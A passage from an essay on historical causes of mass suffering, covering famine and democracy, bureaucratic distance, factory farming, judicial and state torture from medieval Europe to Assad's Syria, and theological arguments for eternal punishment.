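Sen concluded from cases like these that no famine has ever taken place in a functioning democracy with a free press. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) quotes him as saying that famines are easy to prevent and that a government facing elections and independent newspapers "cannot help but make such an effort". The press tells ministers where people are hungry, and elections make it risky to do nothing. Because famine usually threatens less than a tenth of the population, as Sen noted on OUPblog, the victims' own votes will rarely decide an election, so public discussion has to make other voters care.

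Myhrvold-Hanssen's main counterexample is the Indian state of Bihar, where, after a drought, registered deaths were 34 percent higher in 1967 than in 1968. In moderately affected areas, labourers ate 1,280 calories a day and cultivators 1,740. In Malawi, people starved in 2002 despite a free press and several competing parties. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, attributes this to a weak government's quarrels with the foreign donors it depended on. Sudan had an elected government and a fairly free press when a severe famine struck the south in 1988, but southerners had few seats in the assembly.

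One could defend Sen's claim by denying that these democracies were functioning, but that risks making it true by definition. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) counts even Robert Mugabe's Zimbabwe as a democracy for Sen's purposes, because voters could have removed him and the newspapers would have reported a famine.

The claim holds up better as a tendency. In *Famine in the Dark* (World Peace Foundation, 2025), Alex de Waal compares famines with countries' scores for freedom of expression, which run from 0 to 1. In the countries he looks at most closely, every famine at a score of 0.5 or above killed fewer than 100,000 people, except the one in southern Sudan. Censored countries are often also poor or at war, so the comparison can't show how much censorship contributed. The exceptions de Waal identifies mostly involve governments too weak to act or minorities with little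 political influence.

In *Famine mortality, rational political inactivity, and international food aid*, Plümper and Neumayer (2007) explain why such minorities remain at risk. Relief costs other people money, through taxes or higher food prices, so a government may keep more support by letting a small group starve. Elections therefore offer much less protection to people whose deaths would upset few voters.

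### Distance from the victims

Sen's argument relies on people objecting once they learn of suffering. The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman (not the Baumann who writes about s-risks) argued in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989) that modern organisations weaken this response. When a task is divided among many people, each does a small, harmless-looking part and judges himself by how well he does it. He never sees the victims and knows them only as numbers. In support, Bauman cited Milgram's finding that people obeyed more readily when they could not see or touch the Learner.

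The German railways charged the SS a third-class fare for each Jew they carried to the death camps, with half fare for children under ten and a discount for large groups. A clerk could process the bill exactly as he would one for a holiday excursion.

Historians have answered that many officials understood the purpose of their work and approved of it. Yaacov Lozowick began his research on Eichmann's department expecting to confirm Arendt's picture of thoughtless bureaucrats, but concluded in *Hitler's Bureaucrats* that they were committed antisemites who knew what they were doing. Michael Thad Allen found similar conviction among the SS managers and engineers who ran slave labour. Much of the killing was not done from a distance either, since the Germans and their helpers shot about two million Jews, often at close range.

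The historians are right about the people who designed and drove the Holocaust. Bauman's account is more plausible for those at the edges, such as the railway clerks. The organisers needed their cooperation but not their enthusiasm. Distance from the victims makes it easier to keep doing work that someone else wants done, though it doesn't give anyone a reason to kill. In the Great Leap Forward or on a modern farm, the reason for wanting the work done can be quite ordinary.

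### Factory farming

Writers on s-risks cite factory farming more often than any other precedent for suffering as a side effect. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for meat, compared with fewer than 10 billion in 1961. About nine in ten are chickens. The Sentience Institute, a think tank, estimates that roughly three-quarters of farmed land animals live on factory farms. Alison Mood and colleagues estimated in a 2023 paper that fish farms killed another 78 to 171 billion fish in 2019.

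Baumann's explanation is that the cheapest way to meet the demand for animal products happens to involve miserable conditions. Chicken breeding is an example. When Canadian researchers raised a 1957 strain and a 2005 strain on the same feed, the modern birds weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks. Modern birds turn feed into meat very efficiently, but many have trouble walking. The parent birds' hunger itself benefits no one, but breeders keep them hungry because with unlimited food they would grow too heavy to reproduce well.

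Competition makes it hard for one producer to stop causing suffering. Many American chicken companies pay farmers according to how cheaply they raise their birds compared with other farmers in the area, so a farmer who spends more on the animals' comfort is likely to earn less. Chinese officials faced similar pressure during the Great Leap Forward when their neighbours were all reporting record harvests, although they risked being sent to a labour camp, while the farmer risks debt.

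Customers see little of this. Several American states have made it a crime to take a job on a farm under false pretences to film there, although courts have struck down some of these laws. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, 75 percent of American adults said they usually bought products from animals that had been treated humanely. That cannot be true if, as the institute also estimates, about 99 percent of the country's farmed animals live on factory farms. Some of these people were misinformed, and others probably preferred not to find out. Animals also cannot vote, protest or leave, so all pressure on their behalf has to come from people willing to make sacrifices for them.

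The precedent depends on premises about animal minds. The *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024), signed by a group of scientists and philosophers, reports strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates, including fish. The neuroscientist Brian Key denies that fish can feel pain, because they lack the brain structures that produce it in humans. Even people who accept that chickens suffer disagree about how intensely they suffer and how much it matters compared with human suffering. If chickens felt nothing, their numbers would not be evidence of suffering. But most customers do think that chickens feel pain, and they buy chicken anyway. Whether or not they are right about chickens, their behavior is evidence of how people treat suffering they believe in when avoiding it costs money.

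### What wealth and knowledge have changed

Famine has become much rarer. In *Mass Starvation* (2017), de Waal estimates that famines killed close to a million people a year between 1870 and 1980, and less than a tenth as many in the decades after. Richer countries can import food when a harvest fails, and news of hunger now travels quickly. Ignorance and poverty do little to explain the famines that international experts confirmed in Sudan in 2024 and Gaza in 2025, which happened in wars where armed forces blocked food and aid.

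Over the same period, wealth made life worse for farmed animals. China's meat supply was less than 5 kilograms per person in 1961, at the end of the famine, and is now more than 60. Chinese families became rich enough to escape hunger and then to eat meat regularly, and industrial farms supplied much of it.

Wealth seems to reduce unintended suffering when the victims get a share of it, or when helping them requires little sacrifice from others. It increases suffering when people spend their extra money on things that cause it. Knowledge has done some good even for animals. After decades of campaigns and undercover films, the European Union banned the barren battery cage for hens from 2012, and Californian voters approved a ban on selling eggs from caged hens in 2018 by nearly two to one. Many of those voters had presumably been buying such eggs instead of the more expensive alternatives,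 yet they supported a law that raised the price for everyone. These reforms have changed how some animals live, but the number of farmed animals worldwide has kept growing.

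## Why have courts and police made torture routine?

Torturers need their victims to feel pain, whereas the people who collected grain in Mao's China or run chicken farms do not. The pain is usually a means to something else, most often a confession. For about five centuries, until the mid-eighteenth century, courts in continental Europe practised judicial torture, which is torture that courts use under legal rules to obtain confessions or evidence. In *Torture and Plea Bargaining*, Langbein (1978) traces it to a rule that jurists had designed to protect the innocent.

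### The two-eyewitness rule

Medieval courts had left many hard cases to God through trial by ordeal. In one kind, the accused carried a hot iron and a priest later inspected the burn. In 1215 the Church forbade priests to take part, which effectively ended the practice. Italian jurists wanted human judges to be as certain as God had supposedly been, so they allowed a court to convict someone of a serious crime only if two reliable eyewitnesses had seen it or the accused confessed voluntarily. Circumstantial evidence was not enough. If neighbours saw a man running from a murdered man's house, and officers found him with the bloody dagger and the stolen goods, the court still could not convict him without a confession, because nobody had seen him strike.

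Few murders had the two eyewitnesses needed to convict without a confession, so judges began to force confessions out of people they already strongly suspected. Jurists then wrote rules that let a judge order torture only if he had a "half proof", which meant one eyewitness or enough circumstantial evidence. In a murder case, the dagger and the stolen goods each counted as a quarter proof, so together they were enough for the judge to order torture.

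There were further safeguards. The judge was supposed to avoid leading questions, get details that only the criminal could know, and then check them. If the accused said he had buried the dagger under an oak tree, someone had to dig there for it. A confession under torture counted only if the accused repeated it at a hearing a day or so later. Anyone who endured the torture without confessing was supposed to go free unless new evidence turned up.

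These rules failed, Langbein argues, because torture tests how much pain a person can bear, not whether he is telling the truth. A judge could accidentally reveal the right answer. An innocent man who knew something about the crime could make a convincing confession, and some courts barely checked confessions. The second hearing protected almost nobody, because the court could again torture anyone who withdrew his confession. Lawyers had complained about these problems since the Middle Ages, but courts went on torturing because their rules of evidence left them no other way to convict most criminals who acted in secret.

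Unlike courts on the Continent, English courts never made torture part of ordinary procedure. English juries could convict on circumstantial evidence, without a confession. Langbein found only 81 cases between 1540 and 1640 in which the Crown authorised torture. The English of that period still accepted cruelty, since they hanged thieves and burned heretics. This supports his view that torture became routine on the Continent more because courts needed confessions than because people there were especially cruel.

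### Why judicial torture ended

Langbein's *Torture and the Law of Proof* (1977) argues that two changes had made torture unnecessary before Enlightenment writers campaigned against it. From the sixteenth century, governments increasingly sent criminals to the galleys, workhouses or prison instead of executing them. Courts then began to impose these lesser punishments on strong circumstantial evidence, so judges could punish a suspect who had not confessed. Courts were using torture much less by the time rulers banned it. Langbein called the more familiar account a fairy tale. It credits abolition to Enlightenment writers, above all Voltaire and the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria, whose *On Crimes and Punishments* appeared in 1764. Krey's history of German criminal law also attributes abolition to the Enlightenment. Frederick the Great, however, abolished most torture in Prussia in 1740,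 24 years before Beccaria's book.

The legal historian Mirjan Damaška objected that some medieval courts had already punished people on incomplete proof, so the change was less new than Langbein claimed. Langbein's theory also does not cover the French courts' torture of some prisoners under sentence of death to make them name accomplices, which Louis XVI ended only in 1788. Better rules for proving guilt could not have made that kind of torture unnecessary, so moral argument probably mattered more in ending it. The historian Lynn Hunt argues in *Inventing Human Rights* (2007) that eighteenth-century readers learned, partly from novels, to identify with the suffering of strangers.

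Langbein seems to be right about why judges tortured less, but his opponents better explain why rulers later banned torture. The ban may also have been easier to accept because torture often failed. The political scientist Darius Rejali (2007), in *5 Myths About Torture*, cites French records of 785 people whom prosecutors tortured between 1500 and 1750. In Paris 3 percent of them said anything, and in Toulouse, where the rate was unusually high, 14 percent did. But if courts gave up torture largely because they had found an easier way to convict, a government that wanted confessions for some other reason could easily resume it.

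### Confessions in the Great Purge

Stalin's secret police did not need confessions to satisfy a strict law of proof. In July 1937, Order 00447 gave each region of the Soviet Union quotas of "anti-Soviet elements" to arrest, about 269,000 people in all, including about 76,000 to execute. Panels of three officials sentenced the prisoners in their absence. Regional officials asked for higher quotas and usually got them. By November 1938 the panels had sentenced about 767,000 people under this order, about 387,000 of them to death. Across all its operations in 1937 and 1938, the secret police shot roughly 680,000 people.

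The Soviet state could shoot people without a trial, but it still had a use for confessions because the conspiracies it alleged were mostly imaginary and there was little other evidence for them. A signed confession protected the arresting officer, who could use it to show that he had caught a real enemy, while an officer with few confessions risked looking like an enemy himself. Order 00447 also required investigators to uncover all of each prisoner's criminal connections. In January 1939 Stalin confirmed in a telegram to local officials that the party leadership had permitted "physical pressure" since 1937.

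### Tuol Sleng

David Chandler estimates in *Voices from S-21* (1999) that about 14,000 people entered Tuol Sleng, the Khmer Rouge prison also known as S-21. Only about a dozen are known to have survived. The party held that it did not arrest innocent people, so interrogators had to find out what each prisoner had done. They tortured prisoners into writing long confessions to working for the CIA, the KGB or Vietnam, often all three, and lists of their contacts, which the staff called "strings" of traitors. One set of instructions told interrogators to use torture to get answers and not for fun. They were also supposed to keep prisoners alive until the confession was complete.

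Kaing Guek Eav, who ran the prison under the name Duch, told a court in 2009 that he had thought the confessions were at most 40 percent true. He still sent them to his superiors, who chose new victims from the people named in them. Many of his staff ended up as prisoners, so an interrogator had good reason not to report that a suspect was innocent.

### How one confession leads to more arrests

The growth in victims can be worked through with invented numbers. Suppose police arrest 10 people and torture them. Eight in ten confess, each confession contains five names, and half of the names lead to a new arrest. Each prisoner then leads on average to

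*r* = 0.8 × 5 × 0.5 = 2

further arrests. Now suppose a rule forbids the police to arrest anyone without independent evidence, so that only one name in five leads to an arrest. Then *r* = 0.8 × 5 × 0.2 = 0.8.

| Round | New arrests (*r* = 2) | Total | New arrests (*r* = 0.8) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 8 | 18 |
| 2 | 40 | 70 | 6 | 24 |
| 3 | 80 | 150 | 5 | 30 |
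| 4 | 160 | 310 | 4 | 34 |
| 5 | 320 | 630 | 3 | 37 |

After ten rounds the first police force has arrested 20,470 people. The second never arrests more than 10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50, however long it continues. The two forces may be equally brutal in interrogations and differ only in what they do with the names.

A false confession can implicate more people than a true one, because a real conspirator has a limited number of accomplices, while someone inventing a conspiracy can name anyone he has ever met. Prisoners sometimes used this freedom to keep the accusations from spreading. In *The Great Terror* (1968), Robert Conquest retells the story of an Armenian priest who, when interrogators demanded the names of his recruits, named parishioners he had buried in the previous three years.

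The model leaves out a good deal. Forced naming explains only part of the growth, because Soviet police also took many victims from existing files on former kulaks (better-off peasants), priests and ex-prisoners. Real chains also slow down as prisoners start to name the same people, but the two purges ended for other reasons. In November 1938 the Soviet leadership abolished the panels and criticised the police for relying on confessions. Tuol Sleng closed because the Vietnamese army captured Phnom Penh.

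### Torture that leaves no marks

Democracies have also tortured people, though Rejali (2008), in a talk on his book *Torture and Democracy*, calls the authoritarian record incomparably worse. He attributes only about a third of the cases in democracies to national emergencies. Others begin when residents and businesses want the police to clear the streets and do not ask how. In Chicago, Commander Jon Burge and 50 to 60 detectives under him tortured suspects into confessing for about two decades, starting in 1972.

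Rejali also blames legal systems in which judges and juries value confessions highly and police can hold suspects for a long time. In Japan, where police could hold a suspect for more than three weeks and then arrest him again, 86 percent of criminal cases ended in a full confession, compared with 30 to 40 percent in the United States, England and France. The Japanese bar association has found cases of torture from the 1970s onwards. Rejali's explanation resembles Langbein's of medieval torture, although Japanese law does not require a confession for a conviction.

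Rejali spent more than a decade mapping where torturers had used each technique over some 200 years. His best-known finding is that methods that leave scars, such as leg clamps, became rarer, while "clean" methods such as electric shocks, forced standing and sleep deprivation spread. Many clean methods had old, specialised uses. Slave dealers, for instance, avoided whipping people they meant to sell, because scars lowered the price. In the twentieth century, police in Britain, France and the United States took up clean methods, and from the 1960s dictatorships increasingly copied them. Rejali counts about nine countries that used electric torture before 1960, and says the number then doubled every decade.

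His explanation is that reporters and human rights groups were watching. People tend not to believe a prisoner who has no injuries to show, and a government with a bad record could lose foreign aid. The timing fits, but human rights groups also made torture easier to count, so some of the increase after 1960 may reflect better reporting. Cheap electrical equipment could also have helped the method spread.

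If Rejali is right, outside scrutiny might only teach torturers to hide what they do. Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Democracy Does Not Always Improve Human Rights* makes a similar point about courts, which seem to reduce repression overall but also encourage officials to conceal torture. But Rejali also says monitoring has made some governments stop, and he takes the murder of doctors who document torture as a sign that torturers fear them.

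Richard Carver and Lisa Handley compared 16 countries over 30 years to find out what prevents torture. In their summary on International Law Observer, a legal blog, they report that monitoring bodies and prosecutions helped, but less than safeguards at the start of detention, such as prompt access to a lawyer and a judge. Complaints bodies had no detectable effect. APT, the anti-torture organisation that commissioned the study, adds that many improvements in detention began with monitors' recommendations, so the indirect effect of monitoring may be larger. In *Factor interaction in prevention of torture*, Petersen criticises Carver and Handley for not analysing how the measures affect one another.

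Their measure combines how frequent, widespread and severe torture is, but, as Petersen notes, it excludes "ill-treatment", a lesser legal category. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights put five British methods used in Northern Ireland, including hooding and sleep deprivation, in that category. A police force that switched from beating prisoners to keeping them awake could therefore seem to have stopped torturing, a weakness that bears directly on Rejali's claim. The result about early safeguards is less open to this doubt, because the police have little time for either method if a lawyer sees the suspect within hours.

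### Does torture produce the truth?

Rejali doubts that torture usually produces useful information, though a government that thought it did would have a reason to hide it. In records from the Phoenix programme, a CIA-backed campaign against the Viet Cong, he finds that interrogators tortured between 20 and 78 innocent people for each genuine suspect. After Czech agents killed the senior Nazi Reinhard Heydrich in 1942, the Gestapo arrested, tortured and killed thousands of people, but the information that solved the case came from a resistance member who came forward voluntarily and collected a reward.

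Ron Hassner, another political scientist, went to the archives of the Spanish Inquisition because its officials were not ashamed of torture and kept careful records. According to the summary of his figures in benedante's *The Spanish Inquisition and the Effectiveness of Torture* (2020), the court in Toledo tortured 123 of 1,046 suspects between 1575 and 1610, and 29 percent of those it tortured confessed. Inquisitors often spent years gathering evidence before torturing a prisoner. They then told him to tell the truth but did not say what they wanted to hear, which made it harder for him to please them with a lie. Hassner reports, in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Spanish Inquisition and the learning curve* (2020), that people under torture often gave the same information about collaborators, places and events as witnesses who were not tortured.

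By contrast, the historian François Soyer (2017) concludes from the Spanish and Portuguese inquisitions that testimony under torture is highly unreliable. Hassner's comparison of confessions with other witnesses' testimony is good evidence that many confessions were not pure invention. But those witnesses were also facing the Inquisition, and several frightened people can repeat the same false rumour. The Toledo confessions all matched the court's earlier evidence closely enough to convict, but this match measures how far prisoners confirmed what inquisitors already believed. By Hassner's figures, about 87 people endured torture there without confessing, and some of them were presumably innocent.

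Hassner and Rejali disagree less than they seem to. Rejali grants that torture sometimes works but asks which other methods it works better than. Hassner, in his summaries on *Intelligence and Interrogation*, calls torture slow and says it tends to produce only fragments of information even in the best conditions. Neither thinks it could find a ticking bomb in time. The inquisitors, by contrast, had years and mainly wanted to confirm what they had heard elsewhere.

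They differ more over how critics should argue against torture. Hassner thinks critics should oppose it because it is wrong, since the argument that it is useless would fail if someone made it work. Everything Is Horrible's *Does Torture Work?*, a review of his book, answers that politicians rarely listen to moral principles, so critics should keep using the practical argument as well. A member of Rejali's audience noticed another limit of the practical argument. The Gestapo did catch Heydrich's killers, and it did not care what happened to several thousand other people. Inefficiency restrains only torturers who care about harming innocent people, or who run out of men and time.

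### Careers in the secret police

Rejali says that organisations that torture generally choose people for their loyalty and avoid sadists, who get carried away and ignore rules. Scharpf and Gläßel's *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* uses the records of 4,287 Argentine army officers to examine why anyone would want the job. Of these officers, 152 served between 1975 and 1983 in Intelligence Battalion 601, a secret police unit that directed the kidnapping, torture and murder of suspected subversives.

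The worse an officer had done at the military academy, the more likely he was to join the secret police battalion. A typical infantry officer who had graduated first in his class had a predicted 2.5 percent chance of joining, compared with 9 percent for one who had graduated last. The army forced out officers whom it repeatedly passed over for promotion, and those with poor grades rarely got the advanced training they needed to rise. Better officers had little reason to compete for secret police work, because it was unpleasant and carried a stigma. Some officers who served in the battalion then gained access to the training they had missed.

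More than nine in ten of the weakest graduates never joined the battalion. Some of its members worked in logistics or counter-espionage, so the study does not show who personally tortured. Senior officers also decided whom to accept, and they may have preferred weaker candidates because those men depended on them. Even so, career pressure is a worrying motive because every large hierarchy has people whose careers have stalled.

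University of Copenhagen's *Banal but brutal* (2026), an announcement of Scharpf and Gläßel's new book, goes further and presents career pressure, not ideology, as the cause. The book uses data on 15,000 Argentine officers and cases from Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and elsewhere. But the earlier article gives some reason not to rule out ideology. Officers who had trained under previous military governments were more likely to join the battalion, and so were infantry officers, many of whom were nationalists.

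### Syria's prisons under Assad

In December 2024 rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad and opened Syria's prisons. The next month the UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria published *Web of Agony* (2025), which draws on accounts of detention between 2011 and 2020 from more than 2,000 people, including over 550 survivors of torture. Interrogators most often used electric shocks, suspension and similar methods to get information or a confession. The vast majority of survivors said they eventually confessed to crimes they had not committed, and many invented events and the names of associates to stop the pain. Guards routinely made prisoners sign or thumbprint statements they had not read. Some prisoners were treated better afterwards, but interrogators kept torturing others whose answers did not satisfy them.

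The demand for confessions does not explain all of the abuse. Guards routinely beat new arrivals, and they beat prisoners who asked for a doctor or for someone to remove a corpse. They punished people for coming from areas that had opposed the government. Some former staff said that their facilities ordered food for only half the prisoners because the prisoners were "terrorists", and both staff and prisoners described guards stealing what food there was. The Commission classified the purposes of the abuse partly by what guards said at the time, and it accepts that several could apply at once.

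Syrian officials often made little effort to avoid leaving marks on the people they tortured. They sometimes released people with severe injuries or returned mutilated bodies, and communities took these as warnings. Rejali's account of clean torture applies to governments that want to deny torture, but a government that rules by fear may want its own people to know about it.

Investigators who rely on survivors don't hear from the people who died, and survivors may have reasons to deny having worked for the opposition. But other evidence supports survivors' accounts. UN Geneva's *Report exposes systematic torture* (2024) describes a separate UN investigation, which used medical evidence and the Syrian government's own documents to examine more than 100 facilities. GCHRAGD's *Commission of Inquiry on Syria* (2025) reports that when members of the Commission visited prisons after Assad's fall,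 what they saw matched their earlier findings.

The UN Human Rights Council (2025) reports an estimate that over 100,000 people disappeared in state custody. By July 2026, trials over abuses under Assad had begun (UN News, 2026). The new government had promised to respect detainees' rights, but it was holding many of them for long periods without letting a judge review their cases. Rejali and Carver and Handley associate this condition most closely with torture.

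## How much suffering have people thought wrongdoers deserve?

Staff in Assad's prisons who ordered too little food for "terrorists" seem to have believed that these people deserved to go hungry, and were probably not trying to get confessions. Like sadists, retributivists value suffering for its own sake, but only the suffering of wrongdoers, and usually only up to a point.

Most retributivists believe that punishment should be proportionate to the offence. The philosopher Immanuel Kant wanted courts to punish criminals according to their "internal wickedness", and the rule of an eye for an eye limits punishment as well as requiring it. On this view, once a wrongdoer has suffered enough, any further suffering is a new wrong. People can come to support punishment without limit by giving up proportion, or by keeping it and deciding that the offence was so terrible that no amount of suffering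 would be enough.

### What people consider when they set a sentence

Asking people why they punish is not very informative, because they tend to agree with every respectable reason. A better test uses crimes for which the deserved sentence differs from the sentence needed to deter others. If police catch only one embezzler in ten, deterring others requires a much heavier sentence, but the embezzler they caught deserves no more punishment than one who was easy to catch. *Why Do We Punish?* (Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson, 2002) used this difference in three studies with about 1,000 Princeton students.

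In the first study, 336 students each read about one crime and rated how severe the punishment should be, from 1 to 7. Some read about an offender who either embezzled from his employer or illegally dumped toxic waste for profit. Others read about an embezzler who either sent the money to underpaid workers overseas or spent it on luxuries and gambling debts. The researchers also varied how hard the crime was to detect or how much publicity the case would get. The average rating was 4.1 for the less blameworthy offenders, which corresponded to several months in jail, and 5.4 for the more blameworthy ones, which corresponded to slightly more than a year. Detection and publicity made no significant difference.

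Someone who cared only about prevention would also try harder to prevent toxic dumping than embezzlement, so the seriousness of the crime is relevant to deterrence as well as desert, though Carlsmith and colleagues treat it as relevant only to desert. The version in which only the embezzler's motive changed is a cleaner test, and there the gap was smaller (3.7 against 4.5). The students' indifference to detection is harder to reconcile with deterrence. In the second study, they noticed how likely the offender was to be caught but ignored it when they sentenced him.

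The researchers then asked 96 of the students to sentence the same offender again from each point of view. When the students considered what he deserved, the average barely changed, from 3.8 to 3.7. When they considered deterrence, it rose to 4.8, whatever the circumstances of the crime. In the third study, students put more of a company's resources into preventing future crimes than into catching the culprit, but they again based his sentence on what he deserved.

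Other studies mostly support this. *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), an earlier study by the same team, found that the risk of reoffending did not affect sentences either. Jarrett (2006), in *An eye for an eye…*, reports that retribution also guided which information people looked for before they chose a punishment. However, Twardawski et al. (2020), in *Is It All About Retribution?*, warn that people's aims in punishing are malleable and may depend on a study's design.

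Why people have this wish is also disputed. Krasnow et al. (2016) discuss the hypothesis that people punish those who wrong strangers because of a psychology that evolved to deter mistreatment of themselves. Even if that is true, people could have the wish for its own sake and not as a means of deterrence, just as a hungry person can want food without wanting their genes to survive.

These experiments are fairly reassuring about how much punishment people want. The students wanted an offender to get what he deserved, and thought a year in jail was about right for poisoning the environment. But they were judging strangers who had not harmed them. *The Importance of Unfair Intentions and Outcome Inequality for Punishment* found that victims punish more harshly than third parties do, and people who commit atrocities often believe that they or their nation are the victims.

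### Executions that prolonged pain

Courts in Europe and China once sentenced some people to be tortured to death. To break a man on the wheel, an executioner smashed his limbs with an iron bar or a heavy wheel, then tied him to a wheel and left him to die. Courts had heretics burned at the stake. In lingchi, which China abolished in 1905, the executioner cut pieces of flesh from the prisoner before dismembering him. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes such methods as designed "to maximize agony".

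That overstates the usual practice. French judges could add a secret clause to a sentence, telling the executioner to strangle the prisoner at a certain point, sometimes before the first blow. When heretics repented at the stake, Spanish executioners normally strangled them before lighting the fire. In *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (2008), the historians Timothy Brook, Jérôme Bourgon and Gregory Blue argue that Westerners exaggerated how long lingchi lasted. It horrified Chinese people partly because it destroyed the body's wholeness, which is why officials sometimes carried it out on corpses.

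These executions also seem to have been a minority, although the records are incomplete. Frantz Schmidt, who worked mainly as Nuremberg's executioner in the decades around 1600, executed 394 people, the great majority by hanging or beheading. The historians Jaime Contreras and Gustav Henningsen counted about 44,700 Spanish Inquisition cases from 1540 to 1700. Of these, 826, or fewer than 2 percent, ended in the execution of a living person. The Inquisition's first 50 years were deadlier.

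The number of executions could rise quickly when a government felt threatened. Mary I of England had about 280 Protestants burned in less than four years. European courts executed about 40,000 to 50,000 people for witchcraft over roughly three centuries, many of them by fire. Chinese law reserved lingchi for crimes such as treason and the murder of a parent. There is no reliable total for how many people were executed this way.

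The philosopher Michel Foucault thought that such executions were mainly displays of power. His *Discipline and Punish* (1975) opens with the execution of Robert-François Damiens, who stabbed Louis XV with a penknife in 1757 and barely hurt him. Executioners in Paris tore Damiens's flesh with pincers, poured molten lead and boiling oil into the wounds, and had horses pull him apart. Foucault argued that every crime attacked the king as well as its victim, because the law expressed the king's will, and that the execution restored the king's authority by showing his complete power over the criminal's body.

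*Rituals of Retribution* (Richard Evans, 1996) describes a Prussian order of 1749 in which Frederick the Great told executioners to strangle most prisoners secretly before breaking them on the wheel, because the wheel was supposed to frighten other people and not to torment the criminal. This supports Foucault's account of public executions. The crowd still saw a terrible execution, but anyone who wanted the criminal to feel all of it was deceived. The Spanish Inquisition also burned effigies, which cannot suffer, in place of people who had escaped or died.

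But Frederick ordered that prisoners guilty of the worst crimes should feel the wheel. That order is hard to explain if only the display mattered, since the crowd could not tell the difference. Foucault himself describes judges who matched the kind and length of pain to the gravity of the crime, and crowds who turned on the executioner when they thought a sentence unjust. Rulers probably did want a display of power, but it worked best when the people watching believed that the criminal deserved the punishment.

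### Punishment without end

Damiens's judges thought a slight wound deserved hours of agony because the victim was a king. Theologians applied similar reasoning to offences against God, and many concluded that the punishment should never end.

In late Roman times, critics of eternal punishment objected that a sin takes only a short time. Augustine replied in *The City of God* that no legal system makes a punishment last only as long as the crime. A slave might spend years in chains for a single blow, and execution removes a person from the living for ever. This answers the objection well as he states it, but it does not justify endless punishment. A murderer who spends 30 years in prison for a crime that took a minute is still punished according to how bad the murder was.

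Augustine also argued from the seriousness of the offence, which for him was the first sin. He thought that because Adam had enjoyed God so fully, turning away was wicked enough to deserve eternal punishment, and that all Adam's descendants shared the guilt. He cited a verse in Matthew's gospel that promises eternal punishment and eternal life in the same sentence, and argued that it would be absurd to read one as endless and the other as temporary. He still thought punishment would be proportionate in one respect, because the fire would hurt some people less than others.

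A body in a fire soon dies, so he also had to explain how burning could last. He pointed to volcanoes that burned without being used up, and to a piece of cooked peacock that he had kept for a year without it rotting. The Quran gives a different explanation. In the translation on *An-Nisa 4:56*, God says of those who reject his signs, "Whenever their skin is burnt completely, We will replace it", so that they will keep tasting the punishment. In both texts, God removes the limits that death and numbness place on a human torturer.

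Thomas Aquinas wrote that the saints in heaven rejoice in God's justice and in their own escape from punishment. He said they do not rejoice in the punishment of the damned as such, because that would be hatred. He is still often accused of making the pain of the damned a pleasure for others. In the passage that critics cite, translated in New Advent's *Question 94. The relations of the saints towards the damned*, the blessed see the sufferings of the damned so that their own happiness will be "more delightful to them". *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* combines this passage with a line about the blessed rejoicing in the punishment of the wicked, but leaves out Aquinas's distinction.

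*Seeing the Damned from Heaven* (2022), a blog post, adds that the Latin word behind "sufferings" usually means punishment, and that an associate compiled this part of the *Summa Theologiae* from one of Aquinas's earliest works. The charge of sadism is therefore unfair. But Aquinas also says that the blessed will not pity the damned, because nobody can rescue them any longer and wishing for their release would oppose God's justice. This gives even someone who takes no pleasure in eternal suffering a reason to stop caring about the people who endure it.

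### Is an offence against God infinitely serious?

Anselm of Canterbury and Aquinas both developed the idea that sin is in some sense infinite, and the American preacher Jonathan Edwards used it in the 1730s to defend an endless hell. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. An offence is more serious the greater the being it offends.
2. God is infinitely great.
3. So an offence against God is infinitely serious.
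4. Punishment should be proportionate to the seriousness of the offence.
5. A human being cannot suffer infinitely at any one moment.
6. So the punishment must last for ever.

Proportionality normally limits punishment, but in this argument it requires punishment without limit. Much depends on the first premise. One natural explanation of why killing a person seems worse than killing a mouse is that the person loses more, but an all-powerful God loses nothing when somebody sins. Blame also depends on what the offender understood, and no human being fully understands what it would mean to offend an infinite being. The argument also seems to make every sin equally serious, although a defender could answer, as Augustine might have, that the severity of the pain varies.

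Some defenders avoid the argument by saying that the damned keep sinning in hell and so keep earning more punishment. This view doesn't require any offence to be infinite, but it does require that nobody in hell ever truly repents.

Other Christians have denied that the damned suffer forever. The third-century theologian Origen thought that punishment after death purifies people and that all souls, perhaps even the devil, will eventually return to God. The Church condemned this teaching, and Augustine mocked "tender-hearted Christians" who wanted mercy for damned humans but not for damned angels. Annihilationists believe that the unsaved eventually cease to exist, so their loss is permanent but their suffering ends.

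Most Sunni scholars held that unbelievers stay in hellfire for ever, and many regarded the question as settled by consensus. *A Muslim Conflict over Universal Salvation* (Hoover, 2015) describes two fourteenth-century scholars in Damascus who disagreed. Ibn Taymiyya argued that the early Muslims never reached such a consensus, that God's mercy overcomes his anger, and that punishment exists to cleanse souls and so has a natural end. His student Ibn al-Qayyim called the fire "the Great Remedy" and argued that it would be unjust to punish anyone for ever for unbelief that lasted only a lifetime. In 1348 the chief judge Taqi al-Din al-Subki wrote a refutation, after which Ibn al-Qayyim seems to have backed down.

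A hell that ends could still contain an enormous amount of suffering. Ibn Taymiyya relied on a saying that the people in the fire would come out one day, even if their time there matched the number of grains in a great expanse of sand. A merciful view of hell also does not always go with gentleness on Earth. Hoover describes Ibn Taymiyya as a key authority for militants such as Osama bin Laden.

The philosopher David Lewis made a more hostile argument in "Divine Evil", an essay that Philip Kitcher completed after Lewis's death and published in 2007. Lewis focused on the evil God would commit by tormenting people forever, rather than the evil God permits, which philosophers usually discuss. He argued that this torment would be infinitely worse than anything a human tyrant has done, and that people who worship such a God share in the evil, much as an admirer of Hitler does even if he never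 hurts anyone. A believer can reply that the damned choose their own separation from God, though this fits poorly with descriptions of God replacing their burnt skin.

Lewis's comparison of believers in hell to admirers of Hitler leaves out an important difference. Hitler's admirers approve of something that humans did and could do again, while most believers in hell think no human may do what God does there.

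### Leaving judgment to God

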